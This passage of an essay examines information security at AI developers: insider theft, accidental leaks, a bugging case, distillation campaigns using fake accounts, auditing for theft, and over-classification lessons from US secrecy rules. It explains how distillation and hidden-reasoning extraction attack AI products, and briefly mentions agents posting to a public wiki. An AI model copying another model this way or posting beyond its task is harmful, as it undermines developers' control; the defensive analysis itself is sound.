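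Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That should worry other developers more than a skilled theft would, because if a disorganised employee could copy files for eleven months, a careful one might never have been caught.

The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres used to train large models and, according to Reuters, allegedly included chip blueprints. A developer that labels only its weights and training recipes could easily leave files like these in a lower tier.

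### Accidents and a hidden recorder

Some information leaks without being stolen. In March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model, in a data store that anyone could search. The system made new files public by default. Days later, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public release. It blamed human error both times.

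Anthropic's staff presumably knew that neither the draft nor the code was public, so stricter labels would have changed little. Safer defaults, such as software that blocks publication of a file until a second person approves it, would have helped more. The draft stopped being sensitive within weeks, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The company could not retrieve the code, because people had already copied it.

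On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room. The criminal complaint against an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), alleges that he was near the room about six times in September without authority to use it. The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

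Prosecutors later made the broader allegation that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). But a defence motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't necessarily complete.

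A judge released the former OpenAI engineer on a $1 million bond in November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody, as KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports.

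It is therefore unknown whether anything valuable left the building. The weakness exists no matter who planted the device, because labeling a file doesn't protect conversations about it. The complaint also says Alfozan used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Each answer might be harmless alone, but together they could show where and when executives meet, which is an example of the aggregation problem.

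### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The person doing it sends the stronger model a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains a cheaper model to make those answers more probable. In its simplest form, the training minimises

L = −Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the stronger model's answer, and q is the probability that the cheaper model gives to that answer.

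Small amounts of data can noticeably change how a model behaves. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them for less than $100. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA.

A strict tier on weights can't prevent this, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. On Tarnbrook's scale, a tier 3 file produces answers close to tier 0, since the company sells the answers to nearly anyone. To restrict them to named people, it would have to give up most of its business.

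Distillation, however, captures less of a model than stealing its weights would. The distilled model learns only from the answers to questions someone asked, and it may be too small to learn everything in those answers. The White House accepted in an April 2026 memorandum that such copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

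In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Fox News first reported. That is about 670 exchanges per account, or seven or eight a day if spread over three months, which looks like ordinary customer use. OpenAI made similar accusations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

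The NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory in September. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory accuses the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists which American models each one targeted. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies put the total at billions of tokens since 2024. They thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

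The advisory makes the general accusation more credible, but it may not be an independent check of Anthropic's numbers, because the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's own records. Only Anthropic has complete records of its accounts, and somebody had to judge which accounts belonged to a coordinated campaign.

The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the copying helped. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. Testing that claim properly would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do.

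### Protecting the answers

Many developers hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, partly because a cheaper model can learn more from the reasoning than from a bare answer. According to The Next Web, the advisory describes attempts to make models reconstruct this hidden reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI feature that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. Hidden reasoning should therefore have its own label, and someone should regularly test whether it stays hidden.

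Checking customers' identities offers limited protection. Lawfare describes a market of resellers who supply Chinese customers with accounts, foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents. These resellers sometimes recruit people in poor countries to pass checks in person. Just Security concludes that companies' technical defences have proved insufficient and recommends sanctions and other legal penalties.

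The agencies also suggest that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. This could make copying less useful but harm many innocent customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 is distilling, and a detector catches 90% of those accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be distilling. The advisory suggests that developers inform legitimate researchers, but that doesn't help a researcher who uses an ordinary account to see what the public gets. Blocking an account openly, with a right of appeal, seems fairer, although it alerts a distiller, who can then open another account.

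### Warning signs for auditors

An auditor who waits for a leak will usually be too late, but the conditions that make one likely are often visible beforehand:

| Warning sign | What to check | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Copies outside the controlled store | Uploads to personal accounts, and large files missing from the register of approved copies | An approved backup |
| Broad staff access | Who can open the item, compared with who has opened it in the past 90 days | Engineers who need it only in emergencies |
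| Contractors with access | Whether their accounts, devices and logs meet the same rules as employees' | They see only their own small tasks |
| Old checkpoints with a lower label | What each one can do with its safeguards removed | The model is too weak to matter |
| Sensitive facts in ordinary messages | A search of chats, calendars and tickets for the names of restricted projects | The fact is already public |

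Contractors deserve particular attention because a developer may know little about their security. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor's systems. They did not need the weights to use the model. Anthropic's human feedback platforms had a similar weakness on a much larger scale while their bioweapon filters were off.

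The danger from old checkpoints is easy to miss, though none of these cases depended on one. When a new model replaces an old one, staff may relax the controls on all of the old model's files, including checkpoints that were never trained to refuse harmful requests. A checkpoint's label should depend on what it can do rather than on its age.

Employees may stop discussing safety problems in writing if they think a search of messages means managers are reading everything. The auditor can reduce that risk by searching only for a short list of project names and excluding reports to whistleblowing channels.

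### Whether theft is rare

No developer of a leading closed model has publicly reported the theft of a complete copy of its weights. The public record includes only thefts that somebody detected and disclosed, so the lack of reports does not show that such theft is rare.

Suppose a developer would detect 20% of thefts, and half of the detected thefts would become public. Each theft would then have a 10% chance of entering the public record, and there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of five thefts appeared there. The clean record would therefore be less than twice as likely with no thefts as with five, which makes it only weak evidence that theft is rare.

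The assumption about disclosure is plausible. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public only through the press, more than a year later. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer could have its best model stolen and, if no one was hurt, not have to report it under that provision.

The clean record is better evidence against theft by pranksters or criminals than against theft by state intelligence services. A prankster would probably publish stolen weights, as happened with LLaMA, and a criminal would probably try to sell them. Either would be hard to hide for long. An intelligence service would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

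The distillation campaigns also suggest that the accused companies did not have the weights of Claude or GPT, at least when the campaigns took place. Companies with the weights would have little need to buy answers through thousands of fake accounts, because they could generate as many as they liked on their own computers. The campaigns are weaker evidence about the Chinese state, which might keep stolen weights for its own use.

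Developers could replace some of this guesswork with a test. An auditor could hide 20 harmless files with top-tier labels in places where they don't belong, have a trusted employee try to copy them out, and count how many attempts the security team notices. If the team notices only four, "we have detected no thefts" means very little, but if it notices 19, the statement is fairly strong evidence that no ordinary insider has stolen files. Skilled state attackers would be harder to catch than the employee, so the detection rate should be treated as an upper limit for them. A developer that reports no thefts should publish this rate alongside the claim.

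## Finding and lowering labels that are too strict

An auditor can plant decoy files to test whether a company would notice a theft, but nothing alerts the company when a label is too strict. The people who could say that a document is harmless, or that they badly need it, often don't know it exists. An employee who sets labels therefore hears only about the ones that were too loose. If she puts a note in tier 1 and it leaks, her manager will ask why she didn't restrict it, but probably nobody will mention a harmless note she put in tier 3.

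On paper, US Executive Order 13526 provides for sanctions against people who classify information improperly as well as those who fail to protect it. But the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up to study government secrecy, concluded in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) that accountability "barely exists". Little seems to have changed since. In September 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* was still proposing financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, and cash awards for staff who successfully challenge a label.

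Most labels are also copied from older ones or from guides, so one bad entry in a guide can produce thousands of bad labels. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report, found that 94% of classification actions over six years came from people restating classified material or following guides. About three million people could mark information this way, and many didn't realise they were doing it. In fiscal year 2017, the last for which the government published totals, officials made 58,501 new classification decisions and 49 million derived ones, or about 840 copies for each original.

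Cutting the number of people who can classify new information doesn't solve over-classification. The United States had almost 60,000 such officials in the early 1970s, fewer than 5,400 in 1995 and 1,661 in fiscal 2024, yet the government's secrecy overseers still describe over-classification as a longstanding problem. The Commission also found no evidence that having fewer classification levels would reduce secrecy. A short scale may help people apply labels consistently, but they can still routinely choose the strictest one.

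A less obvious cause of overly strict labels is weak protection at the lower tiers. Some officials admitted to the Moynihan Commission that they had improperly classified information because they didn't trust other agencies to protect it otherwise. Cautious staff at a developer will likewise start putting ordinary work in tier 3 if tier 1 documents keep turning up in the wrong places.

### Which estimates are measurements

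The best-known estimates of over-classification are opinions. Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious*, recalls that officials who ran the classification system told the Moynihan Commission only 5 to 10% of classification was excessive. The Commission gave much more weight to Rodney McDaniel, a former senior official on Reagan's National Security Council, who thought only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said about three-quarters of the classified material he read shouldn't have been secret.

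These people had seen a great many secrets, so their views deserve some weight. But none of them drew a sample, and the estimates range from 5% to 90%. The available measurements are more precise but cover much narrower questions:

| Figure | Kind of evidence | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10% | Opinion of officials who ran the system | All classified information |
| About 90% | McDaniel's opinion | All classified information |
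| About 75% | Kean's opinion | What he read |
| 26% | Count of labels that GAO questioned in 2006 | 111 documents from five Defense Department offices, not a random sample |
| 34% | Count of documents with any error, fiscal 2024 | 161 documents from five agencies |
| 8% | Count of successful staff challenges, fiscal 2017 | Labels that employees chose to dispute |
| 64% | Count of documents released at least partly, 1996 to the early 2010s | 1,195 documents that reached an appeal panel |
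| 79% | The same count for fiscal 2024 | 33 documents that reached the panel |

The 34% figure comes from ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), which found that the most common fault was a missing list of sources. A document with that fault may still have the right label. Inspectors also look for labels that are too high or too low, but ISOO published no separate rate for either, so the 34% can't be used as the rate of labels that are too strict.

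The figures on volume and cost are also unreliable. ISOO stopped publishing government-wide counts of classification decisions after 2017 because agencies' data was so poor. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $714 million in 2022, roughly $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether the drops in 2022 and 2023 came from lower spending or different accounting. Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of over-classification, since an agency may classify more because it has more work that needs protecting.

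There is better evidence that too much secrecy can do harm. According to the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy*, the commission found that security policies encouraged over-classification and excessive compartmentalization between agencies, which could cost lives. The CIA, for instance, knew in early 2000 that one of the future hijackers had an American visa but did not get him onto a watchlist until August 2001. Poor procedures and simple oversights contributed to that failure, so it can't be blamed entirely on overly strict labels.

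Some of the commission's records are still secret. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) calls for the release of 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received before the attacks. The board, which advises the president and Congress, says keeping these records classified goes against the commission's stated wishes.

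### Challenges, deadlines and appeals

American classification rules include several ways to prevent or remove excessive labels, and a developer could adapt most of them. The simplest is to ban bad reasons for classifying. President Reagan's 1982 Executive Order 12356 forbade officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The current order has a similar list. A company could copy most of the list, but it has a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets from competitors. It should record that reason openly and never describe it as public safety.

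A written reason also makes a bad label easier to spot. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, requires a written reason for each new classification decision, along with a description of the likely damage and an unclassified paraphrase. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reports that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) considered this a best practice. The paraphrase would be especially useful to an AI developer, because staff without access could learn that a finding exists and ask for more detail.

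Classification guides also need regular review. In a review that ended in 2017, agencies cancelled 221 of their 2,865 guides. ISOO found faults in eight of the nine guides it examined in 2024, and at one agency none of the employees it interviewed knew about the guide.

Time limits work only if somebody enforces them. The Moynihan Commission proposed ending secrecy after ten years unless an agency recertified the need for it, and after 30 years unless release would demonstrably harm a person or a continuing government activity. But according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), exceptions usually override the existing 50- and 75-year limits. A developer whose lower-tier labels expire by default should therefore have software remove them, and should give top-tier reviewers a fixed time to decide.

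People with authorised access who believe in good faith that a label is wrong can also challenge it at the agency and then appeal, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals of agency decisions regarding classification challenges*. Federal employees brought hundreds of challenges in 2017 and won 8% of them. That rate could mean that most of the labels were right or that agencies tend to defend their own decisions. Most challenges came from a few agencies, so staff elsewhere may not have known they could bring one or may have feared annoying their managers.

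Even an unsuccessful challenge can make a label more precise. In 2024 an NSA employee took a challenge to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which includes officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments. The panel upheld the classification but told the NSA to mark which portions were secret. A developer could let anyone with access to an item challenge its label, require someone outside the team to answer within ten working days, and publish the number of challenges and their results each year.

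Members of the public can request a mandatory declassification review of a particular record. If the agency refuses, or takes more than a year to answer, they can eventually appeal to the same panel, which usually releases at least part of the documents it reviews. By the early 2010s, it had released 24% of them in full and another 40% in part, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*. In 2024 it decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agency on the other 7.

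This success rate is better evidence about old labels than new ones. One of the 2024 cases concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and officials may have been right to classify those papers at the time. Requesters also choose which refusals to appeal, so the appealed cases may not be typical. Still, the Federation of American Scientists reasonably concludes from the panel's record that someone other than the originating agency should have authority to lower a label.

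The main problem is delay. About 1,200 appeals were waiting at the end of fiscal 2024. At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need about 86 years to clear them. If it also kept closing 44 a year without a decision, as it did that year, it would need about 21. Three researchers had filed 69% of the pending appeals that LLRX counted. Journalists can rarely wait a decade for an answer, so the process mostly serves historians.

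In August 2026 ISOO said that more than half of the cases waiting for the panel were there because agencies had missed their deadlines. Under new rules from ISOO (2026), the panel can send such cases back, giving the agency another year for a first decision or another 180 days for an internal appeal. Agencies must also update their guides to reflect the panel's rulings, which LLRX had accused them of ignoring. Updating the guides could do more good than sending cases back, since one ruling might correct many labels. Agencies may simply miss the new deadlines too, because the notice sets no penalty for doing so.

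A company's version would need to be much faster. An evaluator or journalist could ask the company to release a particular redacted passage and get an answer within 30 days. If the company refused or didn't reply, a small panel that it doesn't control would decide. The company would also have to publish a list of its restricted reports, with harmless titles where necessary, so that people know what they can request.

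### Cases involving AI developers

Over-classification at an AI developer might mean that a report on a safeguard flaw is still in tier 3 a month after the developer fixed the flaw. No leading developer appears to have published a blind audit of its labels, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

METR found little wrong with the redactions it checked in Anthropic's risk reports. This is mildly reassuring about those documents, but it is not evidence about the reports that no outsider has seen.

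OpenAI's silence about the wiki its agents filled with posts is a clearer case of secrecy hindering safety checks. The posts were already on a public website, so announcing them would have told an attacker very little. Other developers lost weeks in which they could have looked for similar behaviour in their own agents. Nobody knows whether they would have found any, but OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in did prompt a useful search at Anthropic.

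Secrecy has also blocked replication. In January 2020 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could outperform radiologists at reading mammograms. They did not release the code, which they said depended on internal tools. That October scientists led by Benjamin Haibe-Kains objected in the same journal that others couldn't reproduce the work without the code and more detail about the training. Google's researchers then published more detail. The patients' scans deserved protection, but it is hard to see how publishing the training settings could have hurt anyone.

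The public debate about AI safety has also suffered. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI released former employees from them. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already protected the company's technical secrets, so the extra restriction mainly protected its reputation.

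Other cases are harder to judge because the developer gives several reasons at once. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation and dataset, citing competition and safety. The model's size would have interested competitors but been of little use to a criminal. If OpenAI had given a separate reason for each omission, readers could have challenged the weaker ones. Governments can also obstruct debate and testing, as with the unpublished US framework and the export rules that slow biosecurity evaluations.

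### Re-rating 200 labels

A developer could measure its own over-classification fairly cheaply. Suppose Tarnbrook, the invented developer, draws 200 restricted items at random and hides their labels. Reviewers from outside the teams that produced them assign new labels using the company's guide, and judge 60 of the originals too strict. The estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.064

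or about 6 points either way. If the sample really was random, the reviewers would probably have found between 24% and 36% of all the restricted items too strict.

The margin accounts for random sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers catch 80% of the labels that are too strict but wrongly object to 15% of those that are correct or too weak, the true rate would be (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or about 23%. If they wrongly object to 25%, it would be about 9%. Tarnbrook should therefore mix in some items whose proper labels a separate group has already agreed on, to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

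The sampling method also affects the result. Tarnbrook might examine 100 items from tier 3 and find 40 labels too strict, then examine 100 from the lower restricted tiers and find 20. That is still 60 out of 200, or 30%. But if tier 3 holds only 5% of the company's restricted items, the company-wide rate is 21% (0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 20%).

Finding that 30% of labels are too strict would also not justify lowering every label by one tier. If reviewers judged 60 of 200 labels too strict and 10 too weak, lowering them all would loosen the 60, but it would also weaken the 10 further and make the other 130 wrong. The rate doesn't measure harm either, since 59 of the strict labels could be on old meeting agendas and the other on a warning that a second developer urgently needs. Reviewers should record who would have used each item, and whether its label was too strict from the start or became so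 later. A better labelling guide would address the first problem, and an earlier expiry date would address the second.

A repeat audit a year later could reliably detect only a fairly large change. If the rate fell from 30% to 22% in another sample of 200, the margin of error on the difference would be almost 9 points, so the 8-point drop could be due to chance.

### The case for caution

A cautious developer can reply that some over-classification is worth accepting, because it can lower a label later but can't recall a release. Mistaken releases do happen, as at Los Alamos in the 1970s. Caution makes most sense when a short wait will produce better information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that publishing a finding would do 100 units of harm, while each month of secrecy does 4. Publishing today has an expected harm of 10 units. If a month of testing can show whether the finding is dangerous,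 waiting is clearly better. If nobody does the testing, three months of secrecy will do 12 units of harm and produce no new information.

A strict label is therefore much easier to justify if it has a review date. The US government's experience gives little reason to trust that a later review will happen by itself. In 1997 the Moynihan Commission reported that more than 1.5 billion pages of government records over 25 years old were still classified. Agencies had few incentives to release them and always had something more urgent to do.

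Delay in lowering a label can also do permanent damage. A developer might release a test report only after retiring the model, when outsiders can no longer repeat the test. Legislators might vote on an AI bill before seeing a finding that would have changed it. The Moynihan Commission argued that too much secrecy also weakens the protection of real secrets, because people stop respecting labels they see on everything. That is plausible and would undercut the case for caution, but the Commission did not measure the size of the effect.

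Developers can often lower a label in stages. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2 in 2019. It published a small version of the language model in February and larger ones in May and August, then released the largest in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The stages gave OpenAI several chances to stop. By November, two graduate students had built and released a similar model, so continued secrecy would have achieved less. The absence of visible misuse doesn't prove that the initial caution was unnecessary.

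Rules can make even a limited change to a label hard to reverse. US officials, for example, couldn't return some nuclear design information to the Restricted Data category. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* reported in 2012 that Congress was about to change this. Taking information out of the "Formerly Restricted Data" category still required the consent of both the Energy and Defense departments. A developer should let a single reviewer restore a stricter label within its own systems, at least until the item leaves the company. Staff will be more willing to lower a label if they know they can quickly correct a mistake.
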